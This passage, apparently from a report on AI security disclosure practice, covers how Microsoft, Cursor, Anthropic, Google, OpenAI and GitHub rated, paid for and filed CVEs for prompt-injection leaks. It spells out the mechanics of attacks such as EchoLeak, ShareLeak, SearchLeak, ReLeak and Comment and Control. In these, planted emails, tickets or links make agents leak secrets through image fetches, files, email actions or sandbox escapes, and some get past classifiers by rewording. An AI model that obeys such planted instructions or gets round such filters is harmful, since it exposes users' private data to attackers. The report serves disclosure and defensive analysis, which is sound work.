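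According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs called this the first zero-click AI vulnerability and blamed design flaws typical of assistants that retrieve documents. Willison considered it a variant of a familiar attack. As with Rovo, "zero-click" needs qualification because someone has to ask Copilot a question.

Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 and described the flaw as "AI command injection". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives Aim Security's CVSS score of 9.3 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to take any action.

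### CVEs that ask nothing of the customer

Microsoft (2022) explained that it had been issuing CVEs for cloud services only when customers needed to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), it dropped that condition and promised a CVE for every critical vulnerability in its cloud services. It argued that being open about repaired flaws would help it and its partners learn from them.

Microsoft conceded that some customers wouldn't want to spend time on such records, so it tags them "exclusively-hosted-service" and lets customers filter them out. EchoLeak's record has this tag.

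"Critical" here is a grade on Microsoft's own scale, which is separate from CVSS. Microsoft (2023) extended that scale to flaws in AI systems. In the current version, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on their behalf, without any interaction from that user. If the user has to click something, the grade drops to "important".

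GitHub judges leaks through its MCP server by whether the server exceeded the permissions of the user's token. Microsoft classifies vulnerabilities by what the attacker obtained, so an agent that stayed within its permissions can still have a critical one. By that measure the pacman leak was serious. But Microsoft wrote its criteria for its own AI systems, and the agent in that demonstration was Anthropic's. The criteria don't cover how to divide responsibility when one company supplies the model and another the data.

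### What Microsoft pays for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot and pays between $250 and $30,000. Prompt injection falls under "inference manipulation", which earns up to $8,000, compared with up to $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories receives the highest award it qualifies for, so finders have reason to look for a conventional flaw in the attack as well as show that the model followed an attacker's instructions. This gives Microsoft's engineers more reports they know how to fix, but the program pays least for the weakness that all these attacks share.

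The business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a dedicated bounty program for only a month in early 2026, open to participants in a Microsoft hacking event. Under its terms, reports that typically earned nothing included those about flaws that depend on a user's configuration, agents that users had designed insecurely, and any pattern for which Microsoft was "actively investigating broad mitigations". Prompt injection could fit that last description, so Microsoft had considerable freedom to refuse to pay for a leak it might still fix.

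People who found leaks outside the event may have had another way to earn a reward. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft extended its bounties to all its products, including those no program had covered before.

### ShareLeak: a CVE for an agent-building platform

Capsule Security reported ShareLeak, which affected Copilot Studio, to Microsoft in November 2025. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, an attacker typed instructions into a SharePoint form field, and the agent that processed the form followed them instead of its own. The agent then sent data out through an email action the customer had connected. Adversa AI says the platform's defenses detected the leak but did not block it.

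ShareLeak is very close to PipeLeak, for which Salesforce issued no CVE and at first pointed to the customer's configuration. Microsoft patched ShareLeak in January 2026 and published CVE-2026-21520 on January 22, twelve weeks before Capsule disclosed the leak publicly. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 7.5. Microsoft's one-sentence description doesn't mention prompts, forms or email. A customer who read it in January would have learned that Copilot Studio could expose sensitive information, but not which of their agents had been at risk.

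Capsule called Microsoft's decision to issue a CVE "highly unusual", Claw Times reports. EchoLeak already had one, but it affected an assistant that Microsoft had designed itself. With Copilot Studio, the customer decides who can write to an agent and what the agent may do. Microsoft could have replied that the customer had built an unsafe agent, a response its bounty terms would allow a few weeks later. By issuing the CVE, it accepted that the platform was at least partly at fault.

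The CVE looks fairly ordinary under Microsoft's own rules. Microsoft classifies data theft without user interaction as critical, and it had promised to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws. But it doesn't seem to have followed those rules when Zenity reported a very similar attack on Copilot Studio in February 2025.

### Zenity's test and the filter

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes that attack. McKinsey, the consulting firm, had built a customer service agent that Microsoft featured in a video about Copilot Studio. Zenity made a simplified copy, connected it to customer records in Salesforce, and let any incoming email start it, as McKinsey had. Sharbat then emailed the agent, claiming to correct a mistake in its instructions, and asked it to send all the account records to an outside address. The agent sent the records there without any employee taking part.

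Microsoft issued a fix on April 24, two months after the report. It rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Sharbat's detailed timeline includes the rating and the payment but no CVE. If Microsoft didn't assign one, it treated ShareLeak differently from this similar attack on the same platform less than a year earlier, and Capsule had some reason to be surprised.

After the fix, Zenity's emails no longer worked. Microsoft hadn't explained what it changed, but Sharbat's tests suggested it had mainly added a classifier that recognized the malicious text and kept it from reaching the agent. Sharbat compared this to putting one sample of malware on a blocklist, and warned that an attacker could get past the classifier by rewording the request, changing its tone or writing it in another language.

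Sharbat did not publish a reworded email that got through, and Zenity sells security for AI agents, so the warning needed further evidence. Some came later that year. Capsule reported ShareLeak in November. In December, Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) described a simple injection that made a Copilot Studio agent leak credit card details and book a trip for $0. These cases involved different agents, so they don't prove that a reworded version of Zenity's email could have got through, but they show that the platform was still open to injection after a fix that Microsoft considered complete.

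### Why "command injection"?

Microsoft filed ShareLeak under CWE-77, command injection. According to stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), this type of flaw occurs when a program builds a command partly from outside input and fails to neutralize special elements that could change what the command does. For instance, a website might ask visitors for a file name and insert it into an operating system command. If a visitor adds a semicolon and a second command, the computer may run both. The programmer can fix this by making the system treat the semicolon as part of the name.

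Prompt injection resembles command injection, but the harmful part of an email to Copilot is ordinary language, with no equivalent of the semicolon. The term "command injection" may therefore lead a security team to expect a more complete fix than Microsoft can make.

The related type that Microsoft used for EchoLeak fits better. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as CWE-74, the general category for injection into a "downstream" component, one that receives another component's output. In EchoLeak, that component was the browser, which acted on an image tag that Copilot produced. An image tag does have special characters that a program can reliably neutralize. So CWE-74 accurately describes the last part of the attack, in which data leaves through the browser, but not the earlier part, in which Copilot follows the email's instructions.

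Microsoft did not classify EchoLeak or ShareLeak under CWE-1427, the catalog's entry for prompt injection, and its records don't give a reason. It may have used older injection categories because security teams already have procedures for them, or because the flaws it could repair really were of that kind. The practice continued. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), from March, describes another "AI command injection" in Copilot, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), from May, describes an injection into a downstream component. Both have the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which makes the leaks hard to tell apart.

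### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Varonis, which named the RovoBlast flaw in Atlassian's assistant, found that links could also give Microsoft 365 Copilot instructions in the user's name. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's search page. A link to that page can contain a search query, but Copilot treated the query as instructions and carried them out as soon as the victim clicked. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and inserted its title into an image address. Such a title might contain a login code.

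Two ordinary web flaws then allowed the title to leak. Microsoft converted any HTML in Copilot's answer to harmless text only after the answer was complete, by which time the browser had already requested the image. The image address belonged to Bing, an approved domain. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address a user supplies, so it sent the title to the attacker's server.

Microsoft issued CVE-2026-42824, but databases describe it inconsistently. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a command injection that requires user interaction, with a score of 6.5. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists missing authentication, no user interaction, and a score of 7.5. Lutra's version is closer to what Taler describes, because the victim had to click a link. Taler and STAR Labs both report that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft's criteria, which it calls guidelines,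 would ordinarily make a one-click theft "important", so it seems to have rated this flaw more severely than they suggest.

CoSnitch, which Varonis published in August 2026, used similar links against the consumer version of Copilot. The researchers worked out the attack by asking Copilot why it had refused earlier requests. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one click could expose data from services the victim had connected, such as Gmail and Google Drive. A malicious web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page, and those instructions survived a password change. Microsoft issued CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8, and fixed the problem about eight months after Varonis reported it.

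Microsoft had been warned about such links before. The Next Web reports that Taler had used the same one-click technique in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer Copilot that Microsoft learned of in August 2025 and patched in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the technique later worked on the business version too, which was supposed to have stronger protections.

### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, "One Year After EchoLeak". Each attack begins with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, but they differ in how the data gets out.

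One attack used Bing again. Copilot put private data in an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker when the browser loaded the image. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed a click.

Another had Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in Cato's tests they contacted the attacker's address one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, without the employee opening the file. Watching the chat closely, or closing it on noticing something odd, would not have prevented this leak.

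The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato's researchers got past the restriction and had a program send the data straight to an outside server.

Cato reported all three between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft accepted each one, assigned it a CVE and repaired it on its own servers, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports:

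| How the data left | CVE | Fixed in 2026 | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program in the code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 | Critical, CVSS 8.6 |
| Link in a file Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 | Not confirmed by December 3 |
| Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 | Not confirmed by December 3 |

When Cato published, two of the three CVE numbers were still "reserved", meaning the CVEs existed but had no public record. Cato knew of no customers who had lost data.

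### Repaired defects or blocked exits?

One way to read this history is that Microsoft has a working process for fixing ordinary defects. EchoLeak depended on an incomplete image filter and an open redirect. SearchLeak depended on a filter that ran too late, and one of the ReLeak attacks depended on a sandbox that didn't isolate its programs. These flaws would be worth fixing even if nobody could fool the model, and an engineer can check each repair. On this reading, a long list of CVEs is no more alarming than it is for a web browser, whose makers fix security flaws every few weeks and whose fixes are still considered useful.

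In the best example, Cato showed that data could leave the sandbox, which Microsoft had promised was impossible. A similar report would probably qualify under GitHub's rules too.

This reading doesn't fit Copilot Studio well. In Zenity's test, the agent used its intended ability to send email, and nobody bypassed a filter on images or links. The same seems to be true of ShareLeak. Unless Microsoft restricted whom such agents could email, it had to make the model less likely to obey the attacker. In Zenity's case, it appears to have done so only by recognizing known attack text.

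The other reading is that Microsoft keeps blocking individual routes for leaking data while the cause of the leaks remains. Microsoft published SearchLeak's CVE on June 4, and by August 20 Cato had reported another leak through Bing, which supports this reading. If Cato used a different Bing feature, Microsoft could have repaired SearchLeak properly, but the repair would still have been narrow enough to miss a related route. Faisal adds that Microsoft's protections against injected prompts failed to stop any of the three ReLeak attacks, and quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made."

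Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from a pessimistic verdict, but its results still support the second reading better than the first. The same kind of email exploited defects in three unrelated features, and EchoLeak had used that kind of email too. Copilot's new abilities to create files and run code gave attackers more ways to get data out. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, so finding new ways may also be getting easier.

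Blocking the ways data can leave is still worthwhile, and Microsoft can stay ahead of attackers if it checks every new feature for ways to contact an outside server before releasing it. Customers can't easily tell from the CVE records whether it does. The term "command injection" describes how the attacker's instructions reached Copilot, but most of the known defects involve how the data was sent out. A customer who sees that Microsoft has fixed a command injection in Copilot could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Copilot no longer follows instructions in a stranger's email.

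## Cursor, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI: rulings by makers of clients and models

When an agent leaks data through an official integration, the integration's vendor can often attribute the leak to the agent. Supabase called the leak from its databases a property of how language models use tools, and Atlassian lists prompt injection among the risks of MCP clients. The companies that make clients and models have received similar reports, and their answers varied as much as those of the integration vendors.

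### Cursor's reply about Jira

On June 27, 2025, Zenity told Cursor's developers that a planted Jira ticket could make the editor's agent leak secrets. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the agent found and sent out a login token from the developer's code repository. In another test, it found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer and was about to send them. The attacker didn't need a Jira account, because many companies automatically copy support emails into Jira.

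Cursor replied three days later. It called the leak "a known issue" and said that MCP servers present a serious risk, especially those connected to untrusted data. It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. It also suggested using .cursorignore, a file that lists what Cursor's agent should not access, but did not mention a fix.

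Reviewing a server's code helps against a malicious server, but not when a legitimate Jira server delivers a ticket containing hostile text. Using only trusted content would work, but it would rule out Jira at any company that copies outsiders' emails into it, and GitHub for any project that accepts issues from the public. Cursor gave this advice while making servers very easy to add. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* notes that Cursor encourages people to install them from links.

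Cursor's reply left out a better argument, that developers who turn on auto-run mode knowingly give up a protection and can reasonably be held partly responsible. The leak could run unattended only in that mode, in which the agent acts without asking. When Zenity tested the cloud credentials with auto-run off as a precaution, the agent stopped before sending them. Zenity answers that many developers turn on auto-run because approving every tool call is exhausting.

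Zenity also reported that the agent read files outside the project even though Cursor's External-File Protection setting was on. Cursor didn't address this in its reply. It may have meant the setting only to prevent changes to such files, but a developer could easily assume from the name that it also stops the agent from reading them.

CVE-2025-54133 covers a flaw in Cursor's approval step. For links that install an MCP server, the confirmation dialog omitted the arguments of the command Cursor was about to run. Adversa AI later reported a way around the controls Cursor had added. The CVE and the Jira reply together suggest that Cursor considers itself responsible for showing users accurately what they are approving, and users responsible for their decision and for what the agent reads.

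### Anthropic's two rulings on one report

Anthropic makes both a model and several clients, so it has less room to blame another company. In October 2025 Johann Rehberger reported that planted text could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude ran code in a sandbox that by default could reach only a short list of approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. Rehberger writes in *Claude Pirate* (Embrace The Red) that Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it considered the problem a model safety issue.

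Rehberger disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Five days after the report, Anthropic confirmed that data exfiltration vulnerabilities of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the ticket. According to Rehberger, it blamed a process problem. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic told him this only after the attack was public, so it is hard to know whether it would have corrected the mistake otherwise.

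Anthropic (2026) excluded adversarial testing of its models and "content issues with model prompts and responses" in a version of its disclosure policy that it replaced in May 2026. Similar wording in October may explain the original ruling, since an analyst could have filed a report about text that misled Claude under those exclusions. But a network rule that Anthropic had written let the data out. Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox so that Claude could reach only the logged-in user's account, and an engineer could build and test that restriction without making Claude harder to fool.

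After the report was accepted, the route remained open in Cowork, another Anthropic agent. In January, Willison (2026) described in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how PromptArmor had used it there. Cowork's list of approved domains was meant to protect users from this kind of theft, but it again included Anthropic's API. Willison notes that Anthropic, in a later overview of its sandboxes, counted the route among the risks it had missed.

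Anthropic has also repaired a leak without paying the finder, saying it had already identified the problem internally. In July, Willison (2026) described the attack, which extracted a user's name, city and employer through Claude's tool for opening web pages. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links it found in pages it had fetched. Companies commonly pay bounties only for problems they haven't already found, though a finder can't check whether a company had found one. The repair resembles the restriction that would have protected users of Atlassian's Rovo and has the same drawback, since Claude can no longer use that tool to follow a useful link from one page to the next.

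### Comment and Control

The researcher Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found that text written by outsiders on GitHub could make coding agents reveal a project's access keys. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, which all run in GitHub's service for automated jobs. Guan reported the findings to the three companies and published the reports in April 2026. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid a bounty, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. None issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

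Anthropic rated its flaw critical, raised the CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4, and paid $100. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked one command the agent had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method should still work in principle with different text, but had not tried a full bypass.

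A score of 9.4 and a payment of $100 are compatible because they measure different things. The score reflects how much damage an attacker could do. Under Anthropic's current rules, a report that leads the company to document a risk earns $100, and flaws in its GitHub Actions tools generally count as less important than flaws in its core products. Anthropic adopted those rules after it paid Guan, but the amount suggests that it already saw the report mainly as pointing out a gap in its documentation.

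Anthropic's statement is a weak defense for a tool meant to check proposed code changes for security problems, because the changes that most need checking come from strangers. Anthropic could fairly say that a project's maintainers decide which changes start a review and which keys the agent can reach. But Anthropic chose the agent's tools, and Guan argued that a reviewer needed far fewer.

Google paid $1,337 and added instructions to the agent's prompt to resist such text. Guan pointed out that the agent still had the same tools. Supabase had already found that similar warnings around its query results were not enough.

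GitHub first closed the report it received, saying that the problem was a known issue that posed no significant security risk and that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had built protections against this kind of theft, and that the attack got past them. This evidence persuaded GitHub to reopen the report and pay $500, as its bounty rules would lead a researcher to expect. GitHub still called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation" rather than a new vulnerability, though it said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure.

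Projects can keep running an old version of such a tool long after its maker has changed it. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users were definitely still running vulnerable versions, and without an advisory they had little reason to update.

### What the bounty rules cover

All three model makers have published rules that bug finders can read before they start work. Anthropic issued its current public program in May 2026. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describe the program for AI products that Google started in October 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a "Safety Bug Bounty" in March, alongside its existing security program.

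| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Attacks that leak sensitive data without the user's approval or change a victim's account | Attacker text that makes a victim's agent leak data or do harm |
| Proof | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | A verified report showing a clear threat | Success at least 50% of the time |
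| Excluded | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, social engineering | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems in themselves | Jailbreaks, and bypasses of content rules that cause no demonstrated harm |

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own rules. All three companies exclude jailbreaks, which is sensible in a program about theft, because the user is usually not stealing from anyone.

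Google's bug bounty rules exclude prompt injection that merely changes a model's answer, but they cover data theft that results from injection. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives an example from Google's list of eligible bugs, an injection that summarizes a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The highest reward for a bug that lets an attacker steal sensitive data is $15,000, before any bonus for an especially good report. GitHub's rules for Copilot make much the same distinction between injection and the theft that results.

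Google may not pay for a report that meets these criteria if it already knows of the problem. Willison writes that in November 2025 Google listed data exfiltration through its coding editor, Antigravity, as a known issue that it was working on, which made reports of it ineligible for a reward. Cursor and GitHub had also called their leaks known issues. The term is fair when a fix is under way, as Google said, because paying repeatedly for reports of one unfixed problem would waste money. It is much less reassuring from Cursor, which accompanied it only with advice to users.

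OpenAI states most clearly that a hijacked agent is its concern. Its bug bounty program for abuse and safety risks accepts reports "even if they don’t meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", so OpenAI can pay for a leak report and fix the problem without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability. Anthropic had turned Rehberger away by calling the matter "safety", but OpenAI's safety program would have covered a similar attack on its own agents. The program pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that a finder can reproduce consistently, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

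OpenAI's 50% reproducibility requirement keeps its engineers from spending days on a result that nobody can repeat. But an attacker can often try many times. If a planted ticket works one time in ten, an outsider who files 20 has about an 88% chance that at least one will succeed, assuming the attempts are independent. A company with a public help desk should worry about that attack, even though OpenAI's rule would exclude it.

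Anthropic's rules leave the most room for doubt. They don't mention prompt injection, and they exclude "issues related to model content and responses". Someone who read only the rules might reasonably conclude that a leak like Rehberger's was still ineligible, despite what Anthropic told Rehberger in 2025. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. How Anthropic classifies a leak can therefore affect both whether the finder gets paid and whether the public hears of it.

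Under the rules, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding client, also bear some of the responsibility. If a user lets the agent edit files without asking, and other software then runs those files, Anthropic does not consider the result a vulnerability. Its documentation also makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. That is reasonable as long as Claude Code asks for approval. On the paid plans where Anthropic has made auto mode the default, Claude Code asks less often, so users have fewer chances to review.

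### What the protocol assigns

The companies that build MCP clients and servers could in principle settle such disputes by consulting the protocol. *MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?* (2025), a copy of the protocol's early principles, requires the client application to obtain the user's explicit consent before exposing data to a server, and forbids it to send data from a server anywhere else without consent. It also requires users to "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations".

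Read strictly, these principles count against the client in most of the leaks. The developer had not agreed to let Cursor's agent take a secret and prepare to send it to a stranger. Cursor could reply that the developer consented to whatever the agent did by turning on auto-run, but a developer can hardly understand in advance an operation that a stranger's ticket will later trigger. The principles don't specify whether general consent given in advance is enough.

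Servers have to control access to their data, and GitHub's and Supabase's servers did. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance also discusses confused deputies, but it uses the term for a server that stands between clients and another company's service. A malicious client can exploit such a server to obtain authorization the user never gave. An agent that obeys instructions in a planted ticket is also a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, but its authorization is valid, so better authorization checks don't help.

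Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) calls the revision of July 28, 2026 "largely an authorization hardening pass". One new rule requires clients to check which authorization server has answered them. Descope, which sells login software, says the changes move several decisions from developers to authorization servers. These measures make it harder for an outsider to impersonate a service or steal a login, but they don't address an attack made by filing a ticket, which involves neither.

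Another change may make it harder for servers to prevent leaks. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep information between calls now issues a reference, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument of the next tool call. Invariant Labs had proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. If GitHub's server used such a reference to enforce that limit, it would depend on the model to return the right one, and a hijacked model might obtain a new one instead. GitHub could attach the limit to the user's credentials, but it would then apply to all of that user's conversations at once. The client still has access to the whole conversation, so it is now in an even better position than the server to enforce such a limit.

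Akamai, a cloud company that sells security products, went further and wrote that responsibility for critical security boundaries is now "entirely up to the developers". This is too strong for authorization, where the revision gives more specific instructions than before, but about right for planted text. According to WorkOS, the revision also lets servers display interactive pages inside a client, and actions taken on those pages go through the same consent process as other tool calls. The client is therefore still responsible for asking for approval.

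In some workplaces, the person who uses the agent no longer chooses its servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes how an administrator can authorize a connector once, so that it is already connected when employees first log in. This is convenient, and an administrator is probably better at judging a server than most employees. But the employee whose agent will read the ticket can't follow Cursor's advice to "review each MCP server before installation", because the administrator has already made that choice.

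### Where the rulings form a circle

Suppose a company copies its support emails into Jira, and a developer reads them with Cursor through Atlassian's official server. An attacker's email makes the agent leak a key. In its note to customers, Atlassian treats prompt injection as a risk of MCP clients, which the customer chose to use, and describes its server as trusted. Cursor treats the leak as a risk of MCP servers, which the user should have vetted. The developer may have picked Atlassian's server because Atlassian vouched for it. Cursor would call this a mistake, since the server delivers untrusted content, but the developer may not know that outsiders' emails end up in Jira.

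Neither company said anything false. The leak requires a server that delivers a stranger's text, a client that acts without asking the user, and a model that follows the instructions in that text, so each company can truthfully point to a condition that someone else controls. Dividing responsibility this way would be harmless if each party also did its share. Atlassian at least lets administrators block its server from writing to Jira, but Cursor's reply didn't include anything that Cursor itself would do.

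GitHub excludes leaks in which its MCP server stayed within the permissions of the user's token, reasoning that the user decided to trust the content. Anthropic at first closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue. It also told Guan that its review tool wasn't built to withstand prompt injection, which leaves protection to each project's maintainers. When Guan reported a problem in GitHub's own agent, where no outside client could be held responsible, GitHub called it a limitation of the agent's design.

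Anthropic did accept Rehberger's report. In a later overview of its sandboxes, which Willison quotes, Anthropic argues that credentials which never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. With that approach, Anthropic can limit what Claude can reach without first deciding who misled it. But the sandbox and its list of domains belonged to Anthropic, whereas in the pacman demonstration Claude Desktop sent the data out through one of GitHub's tools. Anthropic's rules don't make clear whether it would accept a report of that.

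OpenAI's rules come closest to answering the question for an agent connected to another company's product. They list third-party prompt injection under risks "including MCP", and they make no distinction based on which company's server delivered the text or which tool sent the data out. On a plain reading, if ChatGPT's agent leaked a private repository as Claude did, the person who reported it could claim a reward from OpenAI, provided the attack worked at least half the time, but would get nothing from GitHub.

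## Why most of these disclosures have no CVE

A company can accept a report, pay for it and fix the problem without creating a public record. Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan, but none issued a CVE. Salesforce and Atlassian also fixed leaks in Agentforce and Rovo without issuing CVEs. Microsoft has issued CVEs for most of the comparable leaks in its Copilot products. The CVE Program's rules allow both practices, though they favor Microsoft's.

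### Who decides what counts

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability both as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and as any set of conditions or behaviors that lets somebody violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". An agent that leaks private data clearly harms confidentiality, but it is harder to say which policy it violated. In the pacman demonstration, the token was the explicit policy, and Claude stayed within it. But the owner of a private repository presumably also expects its contents to stay out of public pull requests. The CVE definition covers that expectation too, but under GitHub's bounty rules for its MCP server, only the token counts.

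The vendor is often the CNA for its own products and so applies this definition first. Most of the rules use "should", which the Program defines as a recommendation. A CNA should assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and expects the vulnerability to become public, whether or not a fix exists. If it can't reach a clear decision, it should err on the side of assigning. One of the firmer rules forbids a CNA to decide solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. The Program also requires a special tag on records for products that exist only as hosted services, so these products are eligible for CVEs.

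The CNA rules on insecure defaults are closer to Capsule's view of PipeLeak than to Salesforce's. A CNA should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or causes surprising behavior that the vendor has documented poorly. The CNA may decline to do so if the default is widely known and consistently documented. Supabase would have trouble using that exception because its sample configurations have conflicted with its warnings.

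Under the CVE Program's rules, if a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed. Salesforce's decision to require approval for email therefore looks more like an admission under these rules than it would in a US court. But the Program expanded its guidance on defaults in August 2026, after PipeLeak, and Salesforce could say it was only improving a setting.

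The rules are more lenient about defenses known to be imperfect. Bypassing a detector like this is not normally a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An attacker who rewords an email until Microsoft's classifier misses it has probably found nothing that deserves a CVE. The SalesBleed attack, however, exploited a specific flaw in how Salesforce's Trusted URLs check parses web addresses.

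### How a finder can appeal

A Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs, can overrule a vendor's refusal to assign a CVE. Once a vulnerability is public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond to a request for a CVE. If it refuses or doesn't respond, its Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, must have another CNA assign the CVE. Since August, a vendor also loses the right to decide first whether to assign a CVE if finders can request one only by accepting terms that hinder its publication.

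Before publication, a finder whose vendor denies that a vulnerability exists has to use the dispute process. Under the CVE Program's original policy (2022), disputes started with the responsible CNA and moved up through its Root. A second version of the policy has applied since July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. Red Hat, a Root, lists refusal to assign a CVE as a possible ground for complaint. MITRE, a CNA of last resort, accepts requests directly from finders if the vendor won't make one and the claim is valid under the rules.

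Appeals can succeed. In one dispute described in the minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the program, a CNA challenged a vendor's CNA on a researcher's behalf and ultimately published the record itself. A vendor can still contest a published record, which then carries a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

The CVE Board (2025) has discussed how to handle permanently disputed records. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final ruling, and others preferred to show both views and let users decide. A permanently disputed record would suit the pacman leak fairly well, since GitHub and the finder could both explain their positions where security teams would see them. But none of the finders in these cases seems to have appealed.

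### The weakness type for prompt injection

In November 2024, MITRE added CWE-1427 to its catalog, which covers products that build prompts in a way that makes a model confuse a user's input with the developer's instructions. MITRE's example is a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types a number followed by a request for a pirate poem, and the chatbot writes the poem. The programmer can fix this by rejecting anything that isn't a CWE number. That works because legitimate input has a fixed format, but a bug report or a sales inquiry can contain almost any text.

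CWE-1427 also fits some companies' products in these cases better than others. GitHub's server returned the text of an issue, and Claude Desktop put that text into the model's input, so any fault in how the prompt was built would lie with the client's maker. MITRE lists CWE-1427 as a subtype of CWE-77, command injection, so Microsoft's label for ShareLeak was broad but not wrong.

Vikunja, a task manager, is an example of a good match. Its tool for coding agents copied project titles and task descriptions word for word into the part of the prompt that the agent treated as authoritative, so a project member could write a task that made a colleague's agent run commands. Version 2.7.1 corrected this specific mistake. The agent might still follow a hostile task description it reads elsewhere, but the tool no longer presents the description as an instruction.

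GitLab has also published records of this type. A finder reported one of them, the private-issue leak CVE-2024-3303, through GitLab's bounty program, according to the listing under MITRE's CWE-1427. In October 2026 GitLab published CVE-2026-96893 for a flaw that one of its own employees found. Crafted content could enter an agent's instructions and cause commands to run as another user.

The category gives an unreliable count of such flaws, though. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 32 records in early December 2026. Two of the ten most recent don't involve language models. They concern IBM's operating system for business servers and a Johnson Controls installer, which could both load code from the wrong place. That weakness is CWE-427, so somebody probably typed an extra digit and filed them under CWE-1427. EchoLeak and ShareLeak are missing because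 Microsoft filed them under other types.

### Nothing for customers to install

One explanation for the missing CVEs is that a vendor can fix a hosted service itself, leaving customers with nothing to do. Salesforce's records fit this explanation well. CVE-2025-64320 covers the Agentforce Vibes Extension, which developers download, and MITRE's CWE-1427 listing includes three more Salesforce records from the same day, all for developer tools. Salesforce evidently considers prompt injection a vulnerability in software that customers install, yet ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed, which affected its hosted agents, have no CVEs.

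OpenAI (2025) makes this distinction in its written policy, generally assigning CVEs for software it distributes but not for problems on its own servers. It also assigns none for misconfigurations, and the policy doesn't cover model behavior such as jailbreaks. The distinction is hard to reconcile with the ban on deciding solely by type of technology, although OpenAI could answer that what matters is whether users have to act. Even if a vendor has said in advance that it won't assign a CVE, the Root has to decide once the vulnerability becomes public.

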